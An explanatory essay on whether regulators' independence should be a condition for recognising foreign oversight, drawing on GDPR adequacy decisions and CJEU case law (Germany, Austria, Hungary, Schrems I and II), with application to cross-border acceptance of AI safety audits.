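# Regulator independence as a condition for cross-border recognition of AI oversight

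## What cross-border recognition is, and why independence matters to it

Cross-border recognition means that one jurisdiction accepts another's oversight, or the results of that oversight, in place of its own. For example, a medicines regulator may rely on a foreign agency's inspection of a factory instead of sending its own inspectors. A country may admit radios because a laboratory in the exporting country has tested them. The European Commission allows personal data to flow to countries whose privacy law it judges adequate. Recognition saves time and money by avoiding duplicate checks, but it makes the accepting country depend on foreign officials whom it did not appoint and cannot dismiss.

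Before B accepts anything from A's overseer, it therefore needs to know whether the overseer is competent, works to rules B finds acceptable, and has the power to make companies obey them. B also needs to know whether the overseer is independent enough to report a finding, or open a case, that A's government or industry would rather avoid. This is hard to judge from abroad, because B can send an expert to watch an inspection but nobody can watch an investigation that A's overseer chose not to open.

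Governments now face this question over AI. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Dutch government, nine governments and nine companies committed to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities" and to independent third-party evaluation. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six American companies will hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. A ministry in Ottawa or Tokyo may soon have to decide whether to accept a report on an American model that was written by an auditor in another country and paid for by the model's developer.

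### What a country can recognise

The widest form of recognition covers a whole legal regime. When the Commission adopts an adequacy decision (a finding that a foreign country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there freely), it accepts that country's statutes, courts and regulator together. The other country need not recognise the EU's regime in return. Two-way recognition of rules is rare. *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016), an OECD working paper, found only two examples for goods: the EU's internal market and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand. Both depend on unusually deep economic integration and on shared institutions.

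Mutual recognition agreements are more modest. Under one, B accepts that particular bodies in A are competent to test and certify products against B's rules, and B keeps its safety objectives and procedures unchanged. For example, a German laboratory can check a radio against American requirements before it ships. Correia de Brito and colleagues counted more than 130 of these agreements, but found that few people know how well they work. The one they could trace in detail, between the EU and the United States, dates from 1998. By 2016 only two of its six sectors were in operation, and those covered a fifth of the trade that the agreement had promised to ease. Correia de Brito and colleagues name lack of trust in the other side's regulatory system as one thing that can derail such agreements.

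B can also accept a single result, such as a test report, without committing to accept later ones. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* requires its members to accept foreign test results "whenever possible", even where the foreign procedure differs from their own, if they are satisfied that it gives equivalent assurance. Article 6.1.1 allows them to first examine the "adequate and enduring technical competence" of the foreign body, and it treats accreditation, a formal check of a laboratory against international standards, as evidence of that competence. Article 6 does not contain the word "independent".

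That makes some sense, because B can check a product more easily than a legal regime. If B doubts a test report on a radio, it can take a radio off the shelf and repeat the test, and Article 5.3 of the same treaty lets it make reasonable spot checks. By contrast, under the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, a supervisory authority (the public body that enforces data protection law) exercises its powers on the territory of its own country. If a French customer's records are on a server in Osaka, the French authority cannot go there and inspect it, so the Japanese regulator decides whether anyone does.

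### How the EU makes and ends an adequacy decision

Article 45(2) of the GDPR lists what the Commission must take into account when it assesses a country for transfers of personal data. Point (a) covers the rule of law, human rights, the legislation in force (including the law on access to data by the police and the security services) and individuals' ability to enforce their rights in court. Point (b) requires the Commission to consider "the existence and effective functioning of one or more independent supervisory authorities" with the responsibility and powers to enforce the data protection rules, and a duty to help individuals and cooperate with their EU counterparts. Point (c) covers the country's international commitments, such as treaties on data protection.

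The Commission usually begins with long talks with the foreign government. It then sends a draft decision to the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the supervisory authorities of the EU countries. The Board gives a non-binding opinion. A committee of member-state representatives then votes on the draft and can block it, though by 2025 it had never done so. The adopted decision must define the territory and sectors it covers and, where applicable, name the foreign supervisory authority.

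The order of these steps matters. For the present arrangement with the United States, the two sides announced an agreement in principle in March 2022. The data protection authorities gave their view through the Board's opinion almost a year later, in February 2023, and the Commission adopted the decision in July 2023.

Every adequacy decision must provide for a review at least every four years, and the Commission must monitor the country in between. If it finds that the country no longer ensures adequate protection, Article 45(5) requires it to repeal, amend or suspend the decision "to the extent necessary". The change does not affect earlier transfers, and in urgent cases it can apply immediately. The Commission must also consult the foreign government about a remedy. Companies may still be able to transfer data by other legal routes, such as standard contract clauses, after an adequacy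 decision ends.

These rules are strict as written, but the Commission must act only once it has itself found a problem. Its first review of the eleven decisions that predate the GDPR appeared in January 2024, more than five and a half years after the Regulation took effect. The Commission cleared all eleven without formally consulting the Board. The Court of Justice of the EU can also strike a decision down, and has done so twice, both times over transfers to the United States.

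Article 45(2) leaves unclear how much weight the regulator's independence carries. It obliges the Commission to "take account of" the factors it lists, which is weaker than making each one a condition. Read alone, the wording might allow good courts to make up for a regulator of doubtful independence. The EU's constitutional texts support a stricter reading. Article 8(3) of the Charter of Fundamental Rights places compliance with data protection rules under the control of an independent authority, and Article 16(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union repeats the requirement, which makes independent supervision part of the right to data protection itself.

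In *What is Equivalent?*, Drechsler (2019) argues on this basis that an adequacy assessment must test for independent supervision for every fundamental right the transfer affects. She cites the Court's Opinion 1/15, on a draft agreement with Canada about airline passenger data, in which the judges examined the independence of Canadian supervision as a separate step before reaching their conclusion. How closely a foreign regulator must resemble a European one depends on what the Court means by essential equivalence, its standard for adequacy, which allows protection to differ from the EU's in form but not in substance.

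### What the EU requires of its own authorities

The European Union has spelled out what independence involves for its own member countries. Article 52(1) of the GDPR requires each supervisory authority to act "with complete independence", which the Court of Justice reads as including independence from the government. Articles 52 to 54 turn this requirement into checkable rules.

| Subject | Rule | Article |
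| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions and influence | Members take no instructions from anybody, do not seek any, and stay free from direct and indirect outside influence | 52(2) |
| Other work | Members take on no incompatible occupation, paid or unpaid, during their term | 52(3) |
| Resources | The state provides the people, money, premises and infrastructure that the tasks require | 52(4) |
| Staff | The authority chooses its own staff, who answer only to its members | 52(5) |
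| Budget | The authority has a separate, public annual budget, which may be part of the state budget | 52(6) |
| Appointment | Parliament, the government, the head of state or an independent body appoints members by a transparent procedure | 53(1) |
| Dismissal | Only for serious misconduct, or if a member no longer meets the conditions for the job | 53(4) |
| Term | At least four years, with an exception for some first appointments | 54(1)(d) |

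Under these rules, a government may choose the members if it does so transparently, but it may not direct them afterwards or remove them for a decision it dislikes. Reappointment can still weaken their independence, because Article 54(1)(e) lets each country decide whether members can serve again, and a member who hopes for a second term has a reason to stay on good terms with whoever grants it.

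Articles 52 to 54 bind only EU countries. Article 45(2)(b) uses the word "independent" without defining it or referring to the list above, so a foreign country might satisfy that requirement with different guarantees, or fail it despite having most of those on the list.

### Independent from whom

A regulator can be protected from one kind of pressure and still be exposed to another. The most familiar concern is influence from the industry it supervises. Regulators hire from the firms they oversee and lose staff to them, and they often depend on those firms for information. The GDPR addresses this with limits on outside jobs and benefits, which national law must extend beyond the end of the term of office.

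A minister who wants a case dropped, or a company left alone until after an election, can threaten the regulator's budget or its head's job. Rules on ministerial instructions, terms of office and dismissal exist to block this. They may do little about pressure from industry, and a guarantee against one kind of pressure can even make the other worse. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, score European regulators for their independence from politicians. On their index, a regulator funded by fees from the firms it supervises scores slightly higher than one funded by government grants. Anyone worried about industry influence would probably rank the two the other way round.

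The state itself is also an interested party, whoever governs it. A data protection authority supervises ministries and police forces as well as companies, so it oversees the state that funds it. States also have lasting interests in the success of their own industries and in what foreigners get to see. For example, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, October 2026) relays a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release, and then withdrew the request. The account comes from a single newspaper, and neither the White House nor the companies had commented when the story ran. If an American government body had offered Britain its own test results on the same models while the request stood, the British would have had grounds to wonder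 what it had left out, even if that body was free of industry money and day-to-day instructions.

### Independence on paper and in practice

A regulator may still do what the minister wants even if its statute contains every guarantee in Articles 52 to 54 of the GDPR. Political scientists therefore distinguish formal independence, which is set out in law, from actual independence, which is how freely a regulator makes its daily decisions. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, measure formal independence by criteria much like the GDPR's, including length of term, appointment and dismissal, the source of the budget, control over staff, and whether someone else can overturn the regulator's decisions. For actual independence, they look at conduct, such as how often people move between the regulator and the ministry or industry, how often the regulator is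 in contact with either, and how partisan its appointments are.

Gilardi and Maggetti compare the formal independence of 16 European regulators with their independence from politicians in practice, using Maggetti's earlier data for the latter, and the two are only weakly related. A regression gives a slope of 0.37 with a standard error of 0.43, and formal independence accounts for about 5% of the variation. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, scored as more independent in practice than on paper, and Sweden's scored as less. Gilardi and Maggetti conclude that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. The mismatched cases support that conclusion, but 16 regulators are too few to show that the law makes no difference, because the estimate is compatible with both no effect and a large one.

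Hanretty and Koop studied a larger sample, 87 regulators in Western Europe, but used a cruder measure of actual independence. It was based only on how long chief executives stay in office on average and how often a new one arrives within six months of a change of government. On this measure, formal independence modestly predicts actual independence. A rise of one standard deviation in formal independence adds about 0.2 to the actual independence score, which has a standard deviation of 0.8 across the regulators. The rule of law in the country matters more. A rise of one standard deviation there, roughly the gap between Spain and the United Kingdom, adds about 0.5 by their coefficients.

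Measuring independence by staff turnover misses what the Court of Justice calls prior compliance, in which a regulator works out what the minister would like and does it without being asked. A chief executive who does this will keep the job for years and score as highly independent.

For a country deciding whether to recognise a foreign overseer, the statute is therefore useful but thin evidence, and more useful where courts and governments generally respect the law. Article 45(2) fits this fairly well, since it lists the rule of law and covers the regulator's "effective functioning" as well as its existence. But evidence of functioning takes time to build up. Gilardi and Maggetti report that older agencies tend to be more independent of politicians in practice, and a foreign government assessing an agency that opened last year has little to examine besides the law that created it.

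## The German, Austrian and Hungarian data protection authorities

Directive 95/46, the data protection law that preceded the GDPR, required supervisory authorities in the EU to "act with complete independence in exercising the functions entrusted to them", but it did not define complete independence. Between 2010 and 2014, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) interpreted this phrase in three infringement actions, in which the European Commission sues a member country for breaking EU law. The Commission won all three before the Grand Chamber, the large panel of judges that hears the Court's most important cases. The GDPR kept the phrase, so the judgments still govern how to read its Articles 52 to 54.

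### Germany: ministries that could overrule the regulator

In Germany, a federal commissioner and regional commissioners supervised public bodies. They were responsible only to their parliaments and normally took no instructions from the bodies they supervised. Other authorities supervised companies. Each *Land* (federal state) organised these authorities differently, but all placed them under state scrutiny. The *Land* government, or an office subject to it, could therefore influence their decisions and in some cases cancel and replace those decisions. The Commission complained in July 2005 and sued in November 2007.

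In the CJEU's *European Commission v Federal Republic of Germany* (2010), Germany argued that an authority had to be independent of the companies it supervised and of other outside influence. It considered scrutiny by a ministry an internal check, because the ministry and the authority belonged to the same administration and both had to serve the directive's aims. The central question was whether a government counts as an outsider to its own data protection authority.

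The Court held that the directive's requirement of "complete independence" rules out any external influence on the authorities, direct or indirect. It began with the usual meaning of independence, which is that a public body can act completely freely, without instructions or pressure. Nothing in the directive limited this to pressure from the supervised firms, and the adjective "complete" supported the broader reading.

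The Court then looked at the directive's purpose, which was to let data move freely within the EU while keeping a high level of protection for private life. Supervisory authorities have to balance these two aims. Their independence is meant to make supervision effective and reliable, not to give officials special status. The Court concluded that the authorities must be free from any influence, including the state's, that could affect how they strike that balance.

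Finally, the Court compared the directive with a regulation of 2000 that created the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions and may neither seek nor take instructions from anybody. Because the two laws rested on the same general concept, the Court read a ban on instructions into the directive too.

These arguments differ in strength. The usual meaning of "independent" does not settle from whom a body must be independent, which was the point in dispute. The comparison with the Supervisor could also support Germany, because lawmakers wrote out a ban on instructions in 2000 but had not put one in the 1995 directive, and Germany could say that the omission was deliberate. The argument from purpose therefore matters most, and it holds only if there is some reason to think that a government might want lax supervision of private firms.

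The Court gave several reasons, taken from the Supervisor, who had joined the case on the Commission's side. A *Land* government may take part in data processing through a partnership or contract with a company. It may want access to company databases for taxation or law enforcement. It may also favour firms that matter to the regional economy. These interests all concern private-sector data, where Germany had treated the government as a neutral overseer.

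The Commission did not have to show that any ministry had acted on such an interest. The Court accepted that Germany meant scrutiny only to keep the authorities within the law, but held that "the mere risk" of political influence was enough to hinder their independence. It reasoned that the authorities might comply in advance with what the scrutinising body was known to want and that, because they guard the right to private life, they must remain above any suspicion of partiality.

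Prior compliance helps to explain why the Court did not require evidence of interference. If an official drops a case because she expects the ministry to overrule her, there is no written instruction or cancelled decision to find, so a rule that required proof would miss it. Without that requirement, a government that has not interfered can also be in breach. Germany pointed out that its system had worked for almost 30 years and had been a model for data protection laws elsewhere, and the Court rejected the argument without disputing the record.

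The ruling provides a test for any regulator. A regulator fails if a minister, or a body answering to one, has the legal power to direct, cancel or replace its decisions, even if nobody has ever used that power. A foreign assessor can often check this by reading the statutes.

### Austria: a regulator staffed by the Chancellery

Austria's regulator, the Datenschutzkommission (DSK), had six members with five-year terms, and the law declared them independent and free from instructions of any kind. In *European Commission v Republic of Austria* (2012), Austria argued that the directive required only this functional independence, meaning freedom from instructions in individual decisions. The CJEU held that functional independence was essential but not sufficient, because a government can also influence a regulator indirectly. It found three faults in how Austria had organised the DSK around its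 members.

The Court's first objection concerned the managing member, who ran the DSK's daily business. The DSK's internal rules gave this post to the member who came from the federal civil service, and an official of the Federal Chancellery had always held it. The official's superior could not dictate how to decide a case, but under a general civil service law of 1979 still guided the official's work, corrected faults and encouraged promotion according to performance. The Court thought it conceivable that an official in this position would anticipate the superior's wishes. Austria replied that the DSK had chosen the arrangement itself and could change it. The Court rejected this, because the state has to guarantee the regulator's independence by law.

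The DSK's staff were also Chancellery officials under the same kind of supervision, and the DSK was supposed to supervise the Chancellery. Austria said that the office merely carried out the members' decisions. The Court answered that part-time members with a heavy workload had to rely largely on their staff. It did not object to a budget under a ministry, as long as the way the state supplied people and equipment left the authority independent. The GDPR is now stricter on this point.

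The remaining fault was the Federal Chancellor's right to be informed at all times about all aspects of the DSK's work. Austria defended this as a democratic link between autonomous bodies and parliament, but the Court objected that the right covered everything and had no conditions. A head of government who may ask about any open case can show which cases matter to him without giving an instruction. A narrower duty to report could still be acceptable, and the directive required authorities to publish regular reports.

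Germany joined the case on Austria's side. The two governments argued that the DSK was independent enough to count as a court under EU law, and therefore to supervise data protection. The Court refused to apply the standard for courts and held that complete independence has its own meaning. It also rejected Germany's argument that limited supervision, of the kind German law allows even over judges, was harmless. It could not rule out that the managing member's superior would influence the DSK's decisions.

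To apply the Austrian ruling to another regulator, an assessor would have to find out who appraises, promotes and disciplines the people who prepare its decisions, whether it regulates their employer, and whether ministers can demand information without limit. This takes more work than the German test. Someone who read only Austria's data protection act would have found the clause on independence and the Chancellor's right to information, but not the superior's influence over promotion, which was in the 1979 law.

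### Hungary: a term cut short

András Jóri became Hungary's data protection supervisor on 29 September 2008 for a six-year term. He had to leave on 31 December 2011 because the transitional provisions of a new constitution, which took effect the next day, ended his term. A new authority replaced his office. On the Prime Minister's proposal, the President appointed Attila Péterfalvi to head it for nine years.

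The law under which Jóri took office listed six ways his term could end: expiry, death, resignation, a conflict of interest, compulsory retirement and compulsory resignation. The last three required a two-thirds vote in parliament. Hungary used none of them and did not accuse him of misconduct.

In the CJEU's *Commission v Hungary* (2014), Hungary argued that the directive protected the independence of a regulator's work but gave nobody a right to the job. It said that member countries could choose their own institutional model, and that changing the model was an objective reason to end a term early. It also argued that the new authority was independent under its own statute, and that Jóri had disagreed with the new model and stated that he did not intend to accept appointment as head of the authority.

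The Court based its answer on the risk of prior compliance. If a government may end a regulator's term early in breach of the legal safeguards, the regulator works under that threat for the whole term and may comply with the government's wishes in order to stay. The threat therefore affects even regulators whom the government never removes. The reorganisation did not justify ending Jóri's term early, because the two bodies had essentially the same tasks and the new one took over the old one's files. Hungary was free to change its model, but it had to let Jóri serve his full term or provide transitional measures that allowed it.

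Hungary had a good objection to this reasoning. It argued that if the fear of losing office leads to prior compliance, so does the hope of a second term or another public post, and the directive would then have to forbid reappointment. The Court did not answer this. The incentive to please the government is similar in both cases, although one could reply that a government breaks no legal guarantee by declining to reappoint someone. The GDPR does not forbid reappointment either.

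The test that follows from the judgment is whether the head of a regulator can lose the post early on any ground the law did not already list, including the abolition or merger of the office. Because the Court tied the duty to the safeguards in a country's own legislation, a country that gave its regulator no protection could not, read literally, breach it. The rest of the reasoning largely rules out that reading. Removal at will is a permanent threat of the kind the Court found incompatible with independence. The Court also noted that the European Data Protection Supervisor can lose office early only in strictly limited circumstances.

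The judgment came on 8 April 2014, less than six months before Jóri's original term would have ended. Hungary had argued that the case was inadmissible because it could comply only by removing Péterfalvi, which would repeat the breach. The Court treated the remedy as a separate question and left it to Hungary. So even a court whose rulings bind the government could do little for Jóri, although its ruling may deter other governments. A country that relies on a foreign regulator usually has no such court available.

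### Who controls an independent regulator?

These rulings remove regulators from the control of elected politicians, which Germany had opposed in the 2010 case. Under the German constitution, all state power comes from the people. *Unabhängigkeit der Bundesnetzagentur* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service, describes two ways a public body can meet this requirement. One is a chain of appointments that leads back to the voters. The other is strict obedience to parliament's laws, or democratic accountability for how the body does its job. A minister who can instruct an office, and who answers to parliament for it, normally provides that accountability.

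Germany argued that data protection authorities can intervene against citizens and companies, so a minister must be able to check that they act lawfully. Americans who favour presidential control of agencies make a related argument, that officials who exercise executive power must answer to the elected president.

The CJEU agreed that democracy is a principle of EU law and that a regulator free of all parliamentary influence would be "inconceivable", but not that democracy requires ministerial instructions. Parliament or the government may appoint the regulator's management. The legislature may define its powers and oblige it to report to parliament, and the courts review whether it has obeyed the law. The Court added that Germany already had independent administrative authorities of this kind. Its data protection commissioners for the public sector answered only to their parliaments. Germany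 relied on the distinction that these commissioners supervised government offices and not private citizens.

The reply works well for unlawful orders, which a company can challenge in court, but less well for discretionary decisions. If the law allows a regulator either to ban a useful but intrusive service or to permit it with conditions, both choices are lawful. A court may then have no reason to intervene, and voters who dislike the result can only wait for a new appointment or a new statute. How serious this is depends on how much discretion the law gives the regulator.

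Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has since taken a position close to the CJEU's. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the court held in 2019 that the constitution permits limited departures from the usual forms of democratic legitimacy if something compensates for them, such as effective judicial review or rights that give parliament specific influence over the body concerned.

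### Energy and telecoms regulators

The Court has held energy regulators to the same strict standard of independence as data protection authorities, and in one respect to a stricter one. Kaschny and Lavrijssen (2023) trace this development in *The Independence of National Regulatory Authorities and the European Union Energy Transition*. From 2003 EU law required energy regulators to be independent of the industry, which is roughly what Germany thought the data protection directive required of data protection authorities. Since 2009 it has also required energy regulators to be independent of every other public body.

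In November 2018 the Commission sued Germany over its energy regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The federal government had issued detailed regulations on how to calculate network tariffs, the charges for using electricity and gas grids, although EU directives reserve that task for the regulator. The CJEU ruled against Germany in September 2021 (Case C-718/18). According to the CJEU's digest, it held that energy regulators must be "completely independent" so that they treat companies and public bodies impartially. The law firm White & Case's *European Court of Justice on Independence of German Energy Regulator* adds that this includes independence from the national parliament, which may not restrict the regulator's exclusive powers by statute. By contrast, the 2010 ruling on data protection had expressly allowed the legislature to define an authority's powers.

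Germany again relied on the principle of democracy. The Court repeated its answer from 2010 and added that EU directives themselves come from a democratic legislative process. It also held that the regulator's powers rest on technical and specialist assessment and leave no room for political decisions.

Kaschny and Lavrijssen dispute that last claim. Network charges often make up about a third of an electricity bill. The directive requires them to reflect costs, to be transparent and not to discriminate, but leaves much of the detail to the regulator. Deciding how to divide the cost of the grid means choosing between competing interests, which they consider political. This seems right, and it weakens the Court's reply, which is strongest where the law leaves little to decide. But it does not mean that ministers should set tariffs. Kaschny and Lavrijssen want governments to influence energy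 policy through general guidelines that do not interfere with the regulator's own tasks.

White & Case go further and call independence from the legislature practically incompatible with the German understanding of the rule of law. Germany complied anyway through a law of December 2023, which replaced the ministerial regulations on network access and tariffs with decisions by the Bundesnetzagentur.

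Parliament has kept some control through its power over the budget, its members' questions to the government and the regulator's reporting duties, all of which the Wissenschaftliche Dienste consider probably compatible with the 2021 ruling. Lawyers still disagree about whether the economics ministry may give the regulator instructions in areas that EU law covers. In *Lichtblick II* (2025), the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, found that the regulator's advisory council, which represents parliament and the *Länder*, is also compatible with the regulator's independence.

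The Court was more permissive towards Slovakia. A Slovak law of 2017 had moved the power to appoint and dismiss the head of the energy regulator from the directly elected president to the government. It also made ministries parties to some tariff proceedings. In *Prezident Slovenskej republiky* (2020), the CJEU found that EU law does not in itself forbid either change. A government may appoint and dismiss the head if the directive's safeguards are in place, including a fixed term of five to seven years and dismissal only for misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the post. Ministries may state their views in the proceedings, but they may not pressure the regulator, and its decisions may not depend on their approval.

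The Slovak judgment is limited evidence that the Court tolerates more contact with ministries in energy than it did in Austria, where it condemned even a right to information. The judgment does not repeat the demand that a regulator stay above all suspicion of partiality, but the two cases reached the Court in different ways. The Commission had sued Austria, so the Court judged the Austrian system itself. In the Slovak case, a national court had asked how to interpret the directive and would apply the answer to the facts. The Slovak president alleged that the regulator had cancelled decisions in 2017 under government pressure and replaced them with ones the government preferred. The Court did not examine this allegation because the national court had given it no information about the regulator's practice.

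The rule from the Hungarian case also applies to telecoms regulators. In 2013 Spain merged several regulators into one agency and ended their heads' terms early, including Bernardo Lorenzo's six-year term at the telecoms regulator, which would have run until 2017. According to the case-law site EU Law Radar, the Court ruled in October 2016 that EU law did not prevent the merger. The trade publication PYMNTS reports that the Court nevertheless found that Spain had endangered the regulator's independence by ending the terms before the new agency was in place.

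Data protection differs from other sectors mainly in the legal source of its independence standard. In both the Austrian and the Hungarian judgments, the Court traced the standard to the EU's constitutional texts, so ordinary EU legislation cannot remove it. In energy and telecoms, the details come from directives, which EU lawmakers can tighten or loosen. The EU's telecoms code, *Directive (EU) 2018/1972 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), requires a term of at least three years for heads of regulators, against four in the GDPR. Article 8 of the code, *Political independence and accountability of the national regulatory authorities* (2018), bans instructions but adds that this "shall not prevent supervision in accordance with national constitutional law". Germany had asked the Court for something close to that exception in 2010 and did not get it.

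## The Schrems rulings on Safe Harbour and Privacy Shield

The judgments against Germany, Austria and Hungary bound EU members. The Court cannot order the United States to protect an American official from dismissal, but it can invalidate a Commission decision that finds US data protection adequate. It did so in 2015 and 2020, in two cases that arose from the same complaint by Maximillian Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user.

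### Safe Harbour and the complaint

Safe Harbour was an adequacy decision that the Commission adopted in July 2000 under Directive 95/46. It covered only American companies that promised to follow privacy principles issued by the US Department of Commerce. A company joined by sending the Department a letter that described its privacy policy and named an independent body to investigate unresolved complaints. By September 2013, 3,246 companies had joined.

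The independent body could be a private privacy programme such as TRUSTe. A company also had to be under the jurisdiction of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, or a similar public body that could pursue the company for deception if it broke its promise. National security, the public interest and law enforcement overrode the principles where necessary, and a company had to obey American law where it conflicted with them.

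In June 2013 Schrems asked the Irish Data Protection Commissioner to stop Facebook's Irish subsidiary, which contracted with Facebook's European users, from sending his data to the United States. He cited Edward Snowden's disclosures about surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA). The Commissioner refused to investigate because he saw no evidence that the NSA had accessed Schrems's data and thought the Commission's decision had settled whether American protection was adequate. Schrems sued, and the Irish High Court asked the CJEU whether such a decision binds an independent regulator.

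### From "adequate" to "essentially equivalent"

The directive allowed transfers to countries with an "adequate level of protection" but did not define the phrase. In *Maximillian Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner* (2015), usually called Schrems I, the CJEU held that a foreign country must in fact ensure protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, though not necessarily identical.

The Court's main argument was that a lower standard would let companies avoid EU law by processing data elsewhere. The transfer rules implement the Charter's right to data protection and are meant to maintain the EU's high level of protection after data leave its territory. The Court also relied on the directive's wording, which referred to a country that "ensures" adequate protection through its domestic law or international commitments.

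"Adequate" ordinarily means good enough, so this was a demanding reading. According to *EU framework for transfers of personal data*, a chapter of a University of Amsterdam thesis, several scholars think the Court raised the standard. The Court has kept to it, and in 2017 applied the same test to the draft passenger-data agreement with Canada, which the directive did not cover. A recital of the GDPR now contains the phrase.

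Whatever form the foreign protection takes, it must be effective in practice, so the Commission must examine both the country's rules and how it ensures compliance with them. The CJEU added that the Commission has little discretion in this assessment and that judges should review it strictly, because a wrong finding can affect many people's rights.

In its Safe Harbour ruling, the Court accepted that a country may let companies certify themselves, but only if effective supervision can detect and punish violations. The Commission had relied on the FTC and private complaint bodies for this supervision. The Court objected in paragraph 89 that the FTC's powers extended only to commercial disputes and that the private bodies dealt only with companies' compliance with the Safe Harbour principles. Neither could hear a complaint that the NSA had violated somebody's rights. The Court did not ask whether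 these bodies were independent, and even a fully independent FTC would have failed on this point. An assessor therefore has to establish what a foreign overseer may investigate, because its independence matters little if it cannot hear the relevant complaints.

Because foreign law and practice change, the Court also required the Commission to review periodically whether each adequacy decision is still justified, and to do so in any event when evidence raises a doubt. A court that examines such a decision must also consider what has happened since the Commission adopted it.

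The Commission's record with Safe Harbour shows why this was needed. It published assessments in 2002 and 2004, then a critical one in November 2013, after Snowden's disclosures. By then it had found that a significant number of certified companies did not fully comply with the principles. All the internet companies from which the NSA obtained data through its PRISM programme also appeared to be certified. The Commission concluded that Safe Harbour could not continue as it was, but kept it in force because revoking it would harm the member companies, and opened talks with the American government.

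*EU framework for transfers of personal data* describes the lack of regular reviews as a weakness of the whole system and says that adequacy decisions are prone to political pressure from EU trade policy. The history of Safe Harbour directly supports the first point. It is also consistent with the second, since the Commission weighed companies' interests against a defect it had itself identified.

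The Court annulled Safe Harbour on the narrow ground that the Commission had never stated that the United States in fact ensured adequate protection. It therefore did not need to examine the Safe Harbour principles, but it still said that a law giving public authorities general access to the content of communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. Woods (2019), in *The AG Opinion in Schrems II*, reads the judgment as effectively finding American practices incompatible with the Charter. This describes the judgment's practical message well, but the formal ground left the Commission free to try again with a fuller assessment.

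### Independence from the Commission

The CJEU also applied the independence requirement in answering the Irish High Court's question. Relying on its three earlier judgments, it held that a national supervisory authority must be able to examine a complaint about a transfer "with complete independence", even where an adequacy decision exists. The Irish Commissioner had been wrong to treat the Commission's finding as conclusive.

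The authority cannot overrule the Commission's decision. If it rejects the complaint, the complainant can go to a national court. If it finds the complaint convincing, member countries must give it a legal procedure for bringing the issue before a national court. Only the CJEU can declare the decision invalid, so a national court that shares the doubts must refer the question to it. Until the CJEU does so, the decision binds the authority, which may not suspend transfers because it considers the foreign country's protection inadequate.

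The Court also annulled a clause of the Safe Harbour decision that let regulators suspend transfers only under restrictive conditions, because the Commission's power to recognise a foreign regime did not include the power to limit the regulators' role.

In the earlier cases, independence protected regulators from their own governments, but here it protected them from the Commission, which had made the arrangement with the Americans and had reasons to keep it. The protection is slow, however. The Commission adopted Safe Harbour's successor, Privacy Shield, in July 2016 and the Court annulled it in July 2020, so an invalid decision authorised transfers for four years. If each national authority could instead suspend transfers on its own judgment, the same transfer could be lawful in one EU country and unlawful in another.

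### The Privacy Shield Ombudsperson

Privacy Shield kept Safe Harbour's self-certification and its exception for national security. To correct the fault the Court had found in 2015, the Commission assessed American surveillance law and obtained written commitments from the US government. It acknowledged that legal remedies had gaps. Some grounds for surveillance, such as Executive Order 12333, a presidential order on intelligence gathering, gave people no route to a court. Where a route existed, courts dismissed claims by people who could not show "standing", a sufficient personal stake in the case, which is hard to show when the surveillance is secret.

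The Ombudsperson was meant to fill these gaps. An under-secretary at the State Department held the role, which John Kerry, then Secretary of State, had described in a letter to the Commission. Europeans could complain without showing that anyone had looked at their data. The Ombudsperson would neither confirm nor deny surveillance, but would confirm that the complaint had been properly investigated and that the agencies had either complied with American law or remedied any violation.

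After Schrems I, Facebook explained that it mostly used standard contractual clauses for its transfers, and Schrems reformulated his complaint. The Irish regulator took the new complaint to the High Court, which referred questions to the CJEU. In *Data Protection Commissioner v Facebook Ireland Ltd, Maximillian Schrems* (2020), or Schrems II, the CJEU annulled Privacy Shield because American surveillance law did not limit intrusion to what was strictly necessary (paragraphs 178 to 185) and because Europeans had no effective remedy against it (paragraphs 186 to 197). The Court examined the Ombudsperson under the second ground.

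| Feature | What the Court found | Paragraph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appointment | The Secretary of State appointed the Ombudsperson | 195 |
| Reporting | The Ombudsperson reported directly to the Secretary of State, who was to prevent improper influence | 195 |
| Place in government | The Ombudsperson was an integral part of the State Department | 195 |
| Dismissal | The Commission's decision mentioned no particular guarantees against it | 195 |
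| Powers | Nothing in the decision indicated a power to bind the intelligence services | 196 |
| Enforceability | The government promised that agencies would correct violations, but complainants had no legal safeguards to rely on | 196 |

Appointment by a minister would probably not have disqualified the Ombudsperson on its own, since the GDPR lets governments appoint the members of European authorities. The reporting line was a more serious problem, because it made a member of the president's cabinet responsible for protecting the Ombudsperson from political influence. The Ombudsperson's position within the State Department resembles the Austrian case, in which the regulator's staff belonged to the Chancellery.

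The American letter described the Ombudsperson as "independent from the Intelligence Community", that is, from the bodies under scrutiny. Germany had unsuccessfully argued in 2010 that this kind of independence was enough. The CJEU looked for independence from the executive as a whole, and held that the lack of guarantees against dismissal undermined it. Its reasoning resembles that of the Hungarian judgment on early removal.

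In these paragraphs, the Court referred to the analysis of its Advocate General and did not cite the German, Austrian or Hungarian judgments. An Advocate General is a member of the Court who gives a non-binding opinion before the judges decide. Saugmandsgaard Øe (2019), in *Opinion of Mr Saugmandsgaard Øe*, had relied on case law about the independence of courts, including judgments against Poland. He had advised the judges not to rule on Privacy Shield but set out his doubts in case they did. He also criticised the Ombudsperson's role because it rested on a presidential directive rather than a statute and because no court reviewed the Ombudsperson's decisions. The judges did not repeat either criticism in their findings on the Ombudsperson.

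The Ombudsperson's lack of power was a separate defect. Even with a secure ten-year term, the office would have failed under paragraph 196, because the intelligence services could have ignored its decisions without breaking any legal duty that a complainant could enforce.

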